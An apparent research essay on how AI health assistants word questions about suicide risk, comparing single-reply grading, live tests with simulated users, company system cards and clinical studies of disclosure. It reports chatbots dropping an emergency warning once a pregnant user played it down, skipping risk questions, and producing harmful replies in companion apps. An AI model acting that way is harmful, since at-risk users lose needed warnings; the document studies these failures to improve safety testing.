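| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that pass "asks about suicide" | 100 | 100 |
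| Users who disclose, at the emergency department rates | 8 | 65 |
| Users who disclose, at the outpatient rates for a plain "yes" | 10 | 38 |
| Users who disclose, at the outpatient rates if a story also counts | 34 | 57 |

At the emergency department rates, 57 more users would disclose something after reply B than after reply A, but the test results would show 100 passes for each.

These rates don't predict what an assistant would get, because they partly reflect the clinicians' suspicions and the content of their questions, as well as the wording. They also cover everyone the clinicians asked, at risk or not, whereas all 100 users in the example are at risk.

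The setting also differs, because a patient in an emergency department has a clinician waiting for an answer, while a user can close the app. More than half of the health conversations that Paruchuri and colleagues collected ended after one user message, so many users might not answer either question. But this user has already written that everything seems pointless, and someone that close to disclosing may answer honestly even when the question makes it awkward.

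Single-turn grading has this weakness whatever the size of the gap. The rubric would show no difference between the replies whether reply B helped only three more users in 100 or the wording had no effect at all. A developer who had improved an assistant's questions could not tell from the score whether the work had been worthwhile.

### Scoring the wording

Testers could tell the two replies apart by adding a rubric item about wording. VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, has one. The mental health company Spring Health developed the test, and in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) checked it on 90 live conversations. Clinicians wrote ten user profiles that varied in suicide risk and in how readily the user would disclose it. Three language models each played all ten users in conversations of up to 20 turns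 with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Clinicians and an LLM judge rated five aspects of each conversation, including whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk and whether it confirmed them. To do well on confirming risk, a chatbot must ask at least one clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts when the user shows signs of risk. It gets the worst rating, "High Potential for Harm", if it fails to ask or if its question "pulls for negative responses". Reply A should therefore fail, and reply B should pass.

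In this study, the rule about wording seems to have had no effect on the judge's ratings. The judge, GPT-4o, gave the worst rating 98 times out of 450. The reasons Bentley and colleagues list add up to 98, and none is a leading question. The most common reason, in 45 of the 90 conversations, was that the chatbot never confirmed whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was unsafe.

In the other conversations, the chatbots may have worded their questions well, or the judge, GPT-4o, may have missed the lean towards "no". Compared with the clinicians' majority rating, GPT-4o was somewhat more likely to be too lenient than too harsh on this part of the rubric. Its overall agreement with them was high, at 0.81 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77. In the most common disagreement between two clinicians,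 one rated a chatbot's behaviour as best practice and the other rated it as potentially harmful.

VERA-MH does not score how much the user disclosed. The clinicians did rate disclosure, but Bentley and colleagues used the ratings to check whether each simulated user had behaved as its profile intended, which it often hadn't. If a chatbot asked questions so well that a guarded user opened up, that openness would count as a mismatch with the profile, not as a success for the chatbot.

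### When the test decides what the user discloses

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varies disclosure more deliberately. It tested 18 chatbots on 32,555 conversations with simulated teenagers, based on 106 scenarios that clinicians wrote. Four of the six earlier tests that the paper compares with its own did not score a full conversation.

The researchers let each conversation run until the chatbot did something that a teenager could respond to in different ways. They then copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different response. For example, if the chatbot asked about something the teenager hadn't mentioned, the copies might continue with a plain answer, a partial answer, a hint and a denial. Because the copies were identical up to that point, any later differences came from the teenager's response and from chance variation in the models.

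This is a clever way to study how chatbots respond to different answers, but it prevents the question from affecting the answer. The researchers assigned the denial, so even the best question in that copy would get one. A separate model checked each answer, and the simulated teenager tried again if it had disclosed more or less than the researchers intended. If the chatbot never asked about the hidden information, the teenager brought it up later anyway. A chatbot therefore didn't get the teenager to disclose more by asking well, or by asking at all.

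On five criteria that Mock and colleagues examined closely, failure rates changed more when the teenager refused help or challenged a limit than when the teenager disclosed less. Disclosure may matter more than this result suggests, because the study was designed so that the missing facts came out later, which gave the chatbot another chance to respond. A real teenager who denies having suicidal thoughts may never return to the subject.

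SAFE-Teen scores whether a chatbot checks for danger, but not how it words the question. Chatbots failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of the scenarios where those signs came up. Adding an instruction that the user was a teenager and that safety came first did not lower this failure rate. Mock and colleagues counted a scenario as failed if the chatbot failed in any copy of it, so the rate for an average conversation would be lower.

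Some of the chatbots save the reasoning they produce before replying, which can show why they didn't ask a question. In one case, Grok 4.7 recognised that a teenager was still thinking about self-harm and decided not to ask about it. When a chatbot noticed a risk but chose to skip or delay a step the rubric required, it was almost always because the teenager had already refused help. Respecting a refusal is usually good manners, and hospice doctors also stopped when a patient clearly didn't want to talk about dying. But someone who doesn't want a helpline number hasn't necessarily refused to answer a question.

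### Risk that the user has already stated

Other live tests focus on how a chatbot responds once the danger is visible. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each with companion apps and general assistants. They simulated six users, each in two versions, one with suicidal thoughts but no plan and one with a plan.

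The companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation, compared with 5.0 for the general assistants. The general assistants also differed widely from one another. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4 and GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1, while Grok 4.3 averaged 12.0, about as many as the better companion apps.

An LLM judge rated how much risk each user message expressed and whether the chatbot recognised it. The ratings of user messages could show when someone moved from hints to a plain statement, which is close to measuring disclosure. But Liao and colleagues had decided in advance whether each user would have a plan, and they used the ratings to judge the chatbot's response. The 16 behaviours they scored include listening without judgement and encouraging human contact, but none concerns the wording of a question. A conversation also counts as "Green" if the judge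 finds nothing harmful in it, so a chatbot could get that result without giving support or asking about suicide.

Longer conversations also reveal problems that develop gradually. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a test, SIM-VAIL. Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, and one of six aims, such as playing down symptoms or getting help with a risky plan. The researchers ran 810 conversations of up to ten turns with nine chatbots, and an LLM judge scored the replies on 13 measures related to mental health.

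On average, the replies became more worrying as the conversations went on. In one common pattern, the chatbot began safely and gradually got worse, so a grader who saw only the first reply would have passed it. In other conversations the risk rose and then fell, so grading only the worst reply would have missed the recovery.

The simulated users were instructed to provoke a failure and could end the conversation once they got one. The results therefore show how chatbots behave under pressure and don't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong. The chatbots were also older models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newer versions generally did better than their predecessors. SIM-VAIL doesn't score how the chatbot words its questions or how much information they elicit. Even when the simulated user played down symptoms, the score depended on the chatbot's behavior, not on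 whether it got a fuller account.

### Warnings that disappear

An assistant may also give the right answer and then take it back. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three WhatsApp health assistants. One screens people in India for a breathing programme, one advises on hearing problems in South Africa, and one coaches women in Kenya with or at risk of diabetes. Simulated users reported an emergency, then played it down after the assistant warned them, without adding any new medical facts. The Kenyan assistant initially kept to its warning in only 2 of 9 such scenarios.

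In one conversation, a woman who was 32 weeks pregnant said her baby was moving less. The assistant correctly treated this as an emergency. The woman then wrote that she had felt a couple of small movements and added, "Babies sleep a lot, don't they?" The assistant replied that a couple of small movements "can be normal" and dropped the warning. A grader who saw only the first reply would have given it full marks.

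Here the user asked the leading question. "Don't they?" makes it easy to agree, just as "are you?" in reply A makes it easy to deny. A user who is frightened, or who can't afford a day off work, has good reason to word a question to invite a reassuring answer.

After Mittal and colleagues changed the assistants' instructions and parts of the surrounding software, the Kenyan assistant kept to its warnings in every such scenario. But holding firm isn't always enough. The improved South African assistant refused seven times to tell a parent that a child with suspected meningitis could wait until morning, but it never advised anything more urgent than visiting a clinic or pharmacy soon.

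One fault in the Kenyan system affected disclosure directly. When the assistant passed a concern to a clinician, the software ended the session and returned the user to the main menu. In one conversation, the user's next message mentioned "voices telling me to harm the baby", and neither the assistant nor a human received it. A grader who saw only the assistant's reply would have had little to criticise, because the assistant had passed on the earlier concern and the failure only became visible when the user wrote again.

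SIM-UT mostly scores how an assistant responds to danger that the user has already described. The Indian assistant is a partial exception, because it asks up to three clarifying questions before deciding whether someone can safely join the programme. Two physiotherapists had decided the right answer for each of 43 cases. In the first round, 4 of the assistant's 18 acceptances were wrong, and in the second round, none of its 14 were. A correct decision often depended on getting a missing detail from the user, such as the dose of a medicine, so the results partly reflect how well the assistant drew out information. But they don't separate the effect of how it worded its questions from that of its medical judgement.

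### What companies report about their own models

AI companies publish safety results for new models in documents called system cards. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the main measure for sensitive subjects is the proportion of responses that don't break the company's safety policies. OpenAI modeled its test cases on difficult real conversations, including ones that earlier models had handled poorly, so the failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

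For self-harm, OpenAI also uses conversations that reveal the user's intent as a whole, though typically no single message does. It reports significant gains for GPT-6 Astra on these. They are a much better test of whether a model notices risk than single messages are. But OpenAI calls the test items "prompts", which suggests that the conversations are fixed. If so, the user has already given every hint, and the model only has to put them together.

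OpenAI tests resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules, with an automated attacker that reads each answer and changes its approach over several turns. A similar test could pair the model with someone who is reluctant to talk and score how much that person discloses. OpenAI has also run dynamic mental health evaluations on the earlier GPT-5.4 Thinking, but a high score for safe replies would not show whether users had told the model more.

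OpenAI's earlier report *GPT-5 sensitive conversations* describes a measure called "not_unsafe", which checks only that the model has not produced anything the company's policies forbid. According to the *Addendum to GPT-5 system card sensitive conversations*, an update in October 2025 raised the score for conversations about self-harm intent from 0.874 to 0.933, which probably reflects a real improvement. But reply A contains nothing forbidden, so it would pass, as would a reply that gives a helpline number and asks no questions.

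Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* reports success rates of 98.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 98.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on single messages that involve clear risk. Scores this close to 100% leave little room to measure improvement, though the test can still detect a model getting worse.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows that single-message and multi-turn tests can give different results. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had, but performed about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn testing. These results cover many kinds of harmful requests, and Anthropic tests suicide and self-harm separately. Still, they suggest that a model's score on single messages may not reliably predict how it will handle a conversation.

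The instructions a model is given also affect the results. For the earlier Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic found that some responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had become worse, and largely dealt with this by changing the instructions Claude receives on its website. Testing the model without those instructions is a less reliable guide to the replies website users get, though it may be a better guide to replies in another company's app, which might not include them.

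SAFE-Teen is an outside comparison that includes Google. Its criteria for acute harm cover suicide and self-harm as well as dangers such as abuse and eating disorders. Without the added safety instruction, Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave unsafe or inadequate responses 52.6% of the time on these criteria, compared with 26.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 15.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol. With the instruction, the figures were 30.2%, 10.5% and 12.7%. An Anthropic model did the scoring, so the Claude figures warrant some caution. A lower failure rate also doesn't mean that teenagers disclosed more.

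### Why single replies are still worth grading

Single-turn grading takes far less work than a live test. The 810 conversations in SIM-VAIL contained 6,329 turns, and each turn required a message from the simulated user, a reply from the chatbot and a score from the judge, or about 19,000 steps in total. Grading 810 single replies would take 1,620 steps, about a twelfth as many. Belli and colleagues also point out that trying different models as the simulated user and the judge multiplies the work. Three candidate models give nine possible pairs, and testing every pair soon becomes impractical.

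Single replies are also easier to compare. Every assistant receives the same message, so differences in score come from the assistants, apart from random variation and grading errors. In a live test, the user's second message depends on the first reply, so two assistants may soon be in different conversations. One may score low partly because its simulated user happened to be more difficult. Repeating each conversation reduces this problem but costs more.

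The cause of a failure is also quicker to find in a single reply. A clinician can read the reply, see what went wrong and disagree with the grade if necessary, whereas a VERA-MH conversation can run to 4,000 words. Live tests also have more parts that can break. For three rounds of testing in Kenya, the assistant carried information from one simulated user into its conversation with the next, and it addressed a farmer as a new mother. Mittal and colleagues corrected the fault before the fourth round and warned readers about the earlier scores.

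Some of the worst failures are visible in a single reply. An assistant that describes a suicide method or ignores a clear statement of suicidal intent has failed, whatever the user says next. A developer who tests a new version every day can check for these failures with single messages and reserve live tests for versions close to release.

A single-turn test could include a rule against questions like reply A, as VERA-MH does. The rule would be easy to add, and the clinical evidence is strong enough to justify it, since the better wording has no downside. But the grader would only check whether the assistant follows the rule. To measure whether following it leads users to disclose more, a test has to let users reply.

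## Can simulated users show whether wording draws out disclosure?

A live test with a simulated user can show whether a better-worded question gets more disclosure only if the simulated user reacts to wording as people do. But a simulated user discloses because of either a rule its designer wrote or tendencies the model learned in training, so the test may measure those instead.

Suppose a designer tells the simulated user to reveal thoughts of self-harm only if the assistant asks about them directly. One assistant asks, "You're not having any thoughts of harming yourself, are you?" and another asks, "Are you having thoughts of harming yourself?" Both questions are direct, so the simulated user discloses to both assistants, and both get the same score. The scores would differ only if the model had learned, from the human conversation in its training data, that a negative statement followed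 by "are you?" makes "no" easier to say.

Models pick up some habits of this kind. The simulated patient that Shi and colleagues used had to wait for a direct question about self-harm, but it disclosed more after a clinician's remark about numbness. One exchange can't show whether a real patient would have done the same.

### Rules for disclosure

Designers have good reason to write rules, because language models playing patients tend to volunteer too much information. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) describes this as a documented problem with the models' realism.

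Some simulated users follow rules that reverse how real people respond to questions. In *The Dialogue That Heals* (2025), a test of how well medical chatbots question patients, the basic simulated patient is instructed to reveal only what the doctor directly asks for. If the doctor asks about symptoms in general, the patient gives the main complaint and leaves out where it hurts, how badly and for how long. Real patients gave longer answers to general opening questions than to narrow ones. An assistant that asked open questions would therefore look worse in this test than it should.

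*Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026) presents Evoke-Sim, a simulated client for testing counsellors. The client reveals a motive or an obstacle only if the counsellor specifically asks about it, and reveals nothing new if the counsellor asks for three or more kinds of information at once. However, half the patients at the Toronto walk-in clinic gave GPT-4 a satisfactory answer when it asked about tobacco, alcohol and drugs together, even though asking for so much at once is bad practice.

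*State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) adds a trust level that rises when the clinician is considerate and falls when the clinician is dismissive. The virtual patient hides some facts until trust is high enough. This is closer to how clinicians describe guarded patients, but someone still has to decide what counts as dismissive. If the designer thinks "You're not suicidal, are you?" is dismissive, the patient will disclose less after it, and the test result will simply reflect the designer's opinion.

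If a designer copied the disclosure rates from the emergency department study into the simulated user's instructions, the test would return roughly the same rates. It would then be an inefficient way to check the assistant's wording, since a rubric can do that from a single reply.

*Controllable User Simulation* (2026) describes the trade-off in these examples. If a tester makes the simulated user become frustrated whatever the assistant does, the test can't show whether the assistant calms people down. Similarly, the denials that SAFE-Teen assigned to its simulated teenagers can't show whether the assistant's wording affects disclosure.

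### When people play the part

Medical schools and police forces use actors to train and examine people, so they had this problem long before language models. Conversation analysts have compared some of these performances with real talk.

Stokoe (2013), in *The (in)authenticity of simulated talk*, compared the openings of real police interviews with those of training interviews. Officers did broadly the same things in both, such as identifying everyone present, but more elaborately in training, where an assessor could notice them. They also did some things only in training. The trainees may have been showing that they remembered the course.

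When actors play patients, both the doctors' questions and the patients' answers change. *Assessing health professionals' communication through role-play* (Atkins, 2019) compared 50 consultations from a British exam for GPs with 37 real ones from London surgeries. In 28 of the exam consultations, the doctor soon said some version of "tell me more about", a phrase that was rare in the real ones. The actors began with a line or two from a script, and their answers to the opening question lasted 11.1 seconds on average. Atkins contrasts this with the 27 seconds that real patients took to answer a general opening question in Heritage and Robinson's study.

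In one exam case, an actor said her sister's baby had cystic fibrosis and asked whether her own children would get it. The doctor asked her to say a bit more. She gave a few halting details, ended with "quite a shock really", and left him to continue with closed questions.

One of the real GPs drew out far more by saying almost nothing, and an actor with two scripted lines could not have shown how well this worked. She said "morning", turned from her computer and looked at the patient, who began to describe tiredness, dizziness and bullying at work. When the patient cried, the GP passed her tissues but did not speak again until nearly two minutes into the visit.

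Role-play can therefore make an open invitation look nearly useless or, as may have happened with Roter's trained patients, more useful than it is.

Atkins also found that small changes in an actor's delivery could affect how the conversation went. In another performance of the cystic fibrosis case, the actor stopped halfway through her lines and nodded, as if waiting for sympathy. The doctor barely reacted, the exchange became awkward, and he failed the case.

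In *Can humans simulate talking like other humans?*, Stokoe, Sikveland and colleagues (2020) compared 48 calls to veterinary practices by mystery shoppers, who pretend to be customers to check the service, with 63 calls by real pet owners. Doctors taking an exam know that the patient is an actor, but the staff taking these calls did not know which callers were pretending. The owners mostly wanted appointments, while the shoppers almost always asked about prices, though nobody had scripted this.

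Real callers gave their pet's name without being asked in 27% of calls, and the shoppers never did. When a receptionist asked how much a dog weighed, one shopper said, "oh I've no idea". Some of these differences come from the reason for the call, since a receptionist doesn't need a kitten's name to quote a price for its vaccinations.

Two calls about putting an animal down show a more important difference. The real owner was audibly upset and could not finish the phrase "put to sleep". The shopper also hesitated, but said the full phrase and asked what it would cost. Stokoe and colleagues attribute such differences to what callers have at stake, and warn that getting machines to imitate people is even harder.

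A simulated patient's answers can mention a fear of being kept in hospital if the language model's profile lists one, but answering "yes" has no consequences for the model.

### What people left out

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, compared people with simulated patients using the same assistants. They gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of everyday medical problems, drawn from a set of ten, and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care was needed, from self-care to an ambulance. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except for a control group, who could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

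| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People using the models chose the right level of care about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

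Part of the problem was that people left out information the models needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 the first message was incomplete. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, either because the model asked or without prompting. One person seems to have held back a detail to test the model's suggestions.

Missing facts explain only part of the gap, so better questions from the assistant would have fixed only some of the failures. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but many people left it out of their final answer.

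In the simulated version, GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations, with instructions to use plain language and not to invent symptoms. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and assistant, the simulated patient chose the right level of care in all ten attempts or in none of them. This uniformity is a serious defect in a test of wording, because wording changes how many people say yes. A simulated patient that nearly always gives the same answer would probably show either no change or a jump from nobody saying yes to everybody saying yes.

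The simulated patients also predicted poorly which scenarios people would find difficult. Bean and colleagues fitted lines relating human scores to simulated ones. For naming a condition, the slopes were between −0.17 and −0.01, which means no relationship. For the level of care, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33, which they called weakly predictive.

That description may be too harsh for the level of care. Most of the simulated scores were 0% or 100%, and such extremes flatten the line even when the two sets of scores rise and fall together. If the paper's margins of error are 95% intervals, they imply a correlation of about 0.7 for GPT-4o and 0.4 for Command R+. Each correlation comes from only ten scenarios, but they suggest simulated patients gave some idea of which cases people would misjudge.

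All the models date from 2024, and newer ones may play patients better. The human participants were also playing patients, with symptoms that were not their own, so the simulated patients failed to match even people who had nothing of their own to hide.

Other comparisons have had similar results. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on tasks for AI agents. The simulated users were too cooperative and rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity, which made the tasks easier for the assistant. If a simulated user is never vague, the assistant gets no practice with answers like "not really".

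### Simulated patients that look real

Newer simulators address some of these faults. In *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,053 real conversations between patients and a health chatbot and found that patients differed widely in how they communicated and expressed emotion. They built a simulator that separately sets a patient's medical facts, emotional state, conversational strategy and style. Fifteen people tried to tell its conversations from real ones and were right 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

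Matos and colleagues also had four language models judge how urgently five types of simulated patient needed care, across 1,164 cases that clinicians had graded. The patient's communication style could significantly change the models' judgement, which is a good reason not to test assistants only on calm, articulate patients.

*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives different simulated users the same task. Each user follows a card, hidden from the assistant, that describes their needs and behaviour. In the health tasks, the cards vary how willing patients are to disclose information, while the medical facts stay the same. In the travel tasks, they vary how much users trust the assistant. Varying these traits can show which assistants cope badly with guarded users, which an average over all users would hide.

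But the card sets how guarded the simulated user is. Deng and colleagues check whether each simulated user followed its card and kept to the facts it was allowed to know. A simulated patient could pass this check while reacting to a leading question in a way no person would. The main health score also depends on whether the assistant covered the right questions, so it may not distinguish good wording from bad. Deng and colleagues separately report how many facts the assistant obtained, which is closer to measuring disclosure.

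Simulated users may be most useful where people have little to hide. A student who is stuck on an equation, for example, usually wants the tutor to know. *SimulatorArena* (2025) tested simulated users in mathematics tutoring and document writing, and the best ones rated assistants much as people did, with a correlation of 0.7.

A simulated patient that passes for human may only resemble a person playing a patient. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (2026), Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues asked 50 psychology students to tell GPT-4o's answers from human ones. The students correctly identified only 42% of GPT-4o's dialogues. But the human "patients" were junior doctors acting out cases for medical students.

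Half the students got a hint that computers tend to write more formally and avoid fillers such as "um". Those students were 68% accurate, compared with 55% for the others. A simulated patient that leaves out "um" and "well" gives the assistant fewer signs that a "no" needs following up.

### Why looking real isn't enough

A simulated patient can look real in every conversation and still get the effect of wording wrong. In the psychiatric outpatient study, 14 of 83 patients (17%) answered with a plain "yes". A simulator that said yes 17% of the time, however the psychiatrist worded the question, would match that overall rate. Each transcript could also look authentic, because real patients said both yes and no to both kinds of question. Someone judging the transcripts one at a time would not see what the same patient would have said to the other wording.

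*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) similarly argues that a sales simulator can match real customers on average while being wrong about buyers and non-buyers in opposite directions. Such a simulator can't be used to test whether a salesperson changes anyone's mind.

In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took points in real conversations where a chatbot had challenged or endorsed a user's belief, and compared the user's next message with what a simulated user wrote at the same point. Huang counted users as pushing back if they doubted or rejected what the chatbot said, or insisted on their original view. Huang tested the models on different numbers of conversations, so the table gives the real users' figures for each set.

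| Simulated by | Pushed back after a challenge | Pushed back after an endorsement | Real users in the same conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 20.5% and 8.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 19.7% and 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 21.2% and 9.4% |

Real users pushed back much more when the chatbot disagreed with them. When simulating users, GPT-6 Luna pushed back equally often whether or not the chatbot disagreed. Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back far more often than real users overall, but disagreement raised its rate by a fairly similar amount to theirs. A tester measuring the effect of disagreement would therefore do better with Claude, even though Luna's overall rate is more realistic.

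Luna seems to have responded mainly to whether the chatbot was right. Luna pushed back after 21% of challenges that another model judged correct and 49% of those judged incorrect. The rates for real users differed much less, at 19% and 24%. In one conversation, the chatbot agreed with a user's mistaken claim about black holes. The real user repeated the claim, but Luna, playing that user, argued against it.

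A simulated patient could make a similar mistake with a question about suicide by responding to the subject and ignoring which answer the wording favors. Showing Luna examples of real users' replies brought its overall rate closer to that of the users but didn't make it more sensitive to disagreement. Real transcripts might likewise help a simulated patient sound like a patient without helping it say no when a patient would.

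Huang's result for Luna depends on which replies count as pushing back. After a challenge, Luna often wrote something like "I meant…", and if all such replies count, the gap between Luna and real users disappears. Huang's closer reading suggests that about half should count, which leaves a smaller gap. The result is also less certain because a language model classified the replies and the chatbot's challenges weren't randomly assigned.

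### Testing the simulator first

Researchers can test a particular simulator by giving it a wording contrast whose effect on people is already known and checking whether the simulated users respond the same way. *ConvApparel* (2026), a study of simulated shoppers, calls a broader version of this test "counterfactual validation". If people become more frustrated when a bad assistant replaces a good one, simulated users should too.

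For medical questions, the American trial of "something else" and "anything else" is the best starting point because the researchers randomly assigned the wording. A tester could create a few hundred simulated patients with two or three concerns each and let each patient mention one. The tester could then copy every conversation, ask about "something else" in one copy and "anything else" in the other, and count how many patients say yes to each.

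The gap among real patients was 37 percentage points. Because there were so few patients, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 57 points, and a simulator with a gap in that range would pass. Simulated patients with only one concern should also not invent others, since the real patients didn't. The gaps in the suicide studies are less suitable targets because the clinicians in those studies chose their own questions.

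Huang's comparison is a check of this kind, though on ordinary chatbot conversations. Researchers have also tested whether simulated survey respondents reproduce known wording effects. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) repeated an experiment in which people read news-style messages about subjects such as crime and health care. The simulated respondents showed the same pattern as people, but reacted too strongly. The messages moved people's opinions by 0.10 standard deviations on average, and those of one model's basic simulated respondents by 0.64. A better method reduced the effects, but they remained several times too large. A developer who tested wording on a simulated patient with the same fault would greatly overestimate the effect of changing one word.

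Other evidence is less encouraging. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that models did not react as people do to small rewordings that changed the meaning. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) examined simulated choices between flights and found that the effect of a framing cue could reverse when the rest of the question changed slightly. A tester should therefore try many versions of the surrounding conversation.

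Some designers want simulated users to be insensitive to wording. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates people using coding agents, checks that its simulated users behave the same when someone paraphrases a turn. This makes sense for a programmer who wants a bug fixed. But "anything else" and "something else" are also paraphrases, and a simulated patient that treated them alike would fail the medical check.

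A simulated user can also respond to wording for reasons that have nothing to do with people. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), the same simulated user completed 62.8% of tasks correctly when the assistant reported only success or failure, and 92.8% when the assistant repeated what it had just tried. The repetition helped because the simulated user had been losing track. Doctors who summarise what they have heard also seem to learn more from patients, but an assistant that summarised could score better just by reminding the simulated user what was in its profile.

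Even a simulator that passes may pass for the wrong reason. People often ask plainly about suicide because they already suspect it, so a model may have learned that plain questions tend to come before a "yes". A plain question could then lead the model to simulate a more distressed patient. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) examines this kind of confounding in simulated experiments. Giving the model a detailed profile, including whether the patient has suicidal thoughts, should reduce the problem. The result of the American trial may also be in the model's training data, because the trial is a standard teaching example. A tester could guard against this by including wording contrasts that researchers have tried on people but not yet published.

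A simulator that passes the test could still be wrong about other disclosures. A simulated patient might react realistically when its second concern is a sore knee but not when it is suicidal thoughts.

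## How could the clinical findings guide and test an assistant's questions?

The research on clinicians suggests several ways to improve an assistant's questions. The evidence for them ranges from a randomised trial to a handful of recordings, and nearly all of it comes from conversations between people.

### Choosing how to ask

The best-supported choice is to avoid wording that invites a "no" when asking about risk. In the American trial, changing one word changed how often patients said yes, and both studies of suicide questions in mental health services suggest the same effect, though its size is less certain than its direction. McCabe and colleagues add that every yes/no question leans toward one answer, so telling an assistant to ask neutrally doesn't solve the problem. The developer has to decide which way the question leans, and "Are you having thoughts of ending your life?" leans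 toward "yes", which is safer.

The recommendation to ask one thing at a time needs less evidence, because a "no" to a double question is ambiguous whether a clinician or an assistant asks it. Splitting the question adds one message.

Open questions draw longer answers, but it is less clear that they lead people to disclose things they would rather hide. According to *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes*, a typical opening question often brings out only one of a primary care patient's three or so concerns. An assistant should therefore ask "Is there something else?" before it writes a long reply to the first concern.

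The reason to ask early is different for an assistant than for a clinician. Clinic visits have limited time, and *Agenda Setting in Outpatient Consultation of Older Adults With Long‐COVID* describes problems that go unmet because patients raise them as the visit is ending. An assistant has no next appointment to get to, but many users leave after one message and won't see a question that comes three replies later. Still, in the British recordings, asking early mainly changed when patients raised their concerns, so it may not lead to much more disclosure. Asking early also doesn't mean opening with a question about suicide, which many people need time to approach.

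When a user answers a yes/no question with a story, the assistant should ask about the story. The clinical support for this comes from individual recordings, such as those of the hospice doctors. *Optimal Question Selection from a Large Question Bank for Clinical Field Recovery* (2026) adds a comparison using simulated psychiatric patients. A fixed form had one question for each topic, while a language model chose each question based on earlier answers. The form did nearly as well with most of the patients. The form's results fell sharply with guarded patients who gave short answers, but the language model still recovered the clinical facts with 89% accuracy because it could ask again or try a different question. A simulated patient may disclose more on the second attempt simply because its instructions allow it to, so this is stronger evidence against fixed forms than for asking twice.

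Asking for the user's view before giving bad news has the weakest support as a way to increase disclosure. Suppose a user pastes in a biopsy report that shows cancer. The assistant could learn whether the user already knows by asking what the doctor has said so far. But if the user has asked "Is this cancer?", the assistant should give a short warning and then the answer, as a doctor should with a patient, before asking what worries the user most.

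The developer also has to get the assistant to follow these choices. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on messages that disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Telling the models that a message expressed suicidal thoughts made them more willing to engage, but did not reliably make their replies less risky. A response protocol developed by clinicians reduced both refusals and risky replies. An instruction such as "this user may be at risk" is therefore probably too vague, and the developer should specify what the assistant should do. Even clear instructions can fail, as when GPT-4 accepted nearly every unclear answer in the Toronto clinic. For the few questions that matter most, the software could insert the exact sentence instead of leaving the wording to the model.

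### One conversation, written twice

A man who has been thinking about suicide and hasn't told anyone might write to an assistant, "Can't sleep since I lost my job. What can I take?"

In the first version, the assistant says it is sorry to hear that and gives seven tips for better sleep. It then asks, "Do you have any low mood, loss of appetite or thoughts of harming yourself?" The man replies that he is a bit low and not eating much. The assistant explains that this is common after losing a job, suggests seeing a GP, and asks, "Anything else I can help with?" He types "no thanks".

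The assistant was polite and its advice was sound. It asked about self-harm, but at the bottom of a long message, in wording that favours a "no", and alongside two easier subjects. The man answered the easy parts, and the assistant carried on as if he had said no to the question about self-harm.

Interviewers sometimes fill such gaps with their own guesses. Shi and colleagues found that both clinicians and GPT-4o gave answers on subjects that nobody had raised in the transcript, and GPT-4o did so 2.5 times as often per interview as clinicians. All these guesses were that the patient did not have the characteristic in question, and 95% of GPT-4o's were right. Guessing "no" is usually right because most people don't have most problems, but for the same reason it will nearly always miss a rare and serious one.

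In the second version, the assistant says it will get to what he could take, and asks, "What are the nights like?" He writes that he wakes at four and lies there thinking what's the point. The assistant asks what goes through his mind when he thinks "what's the point". He says his family would manage better without him. The assistant asks, "Are you having thoughts of ending your life?" and he writes, "sometimes. wouldn't do it though." The assistant thanks him for saying so, asks him to say more about those thoughts, and then turns to who could help him today.

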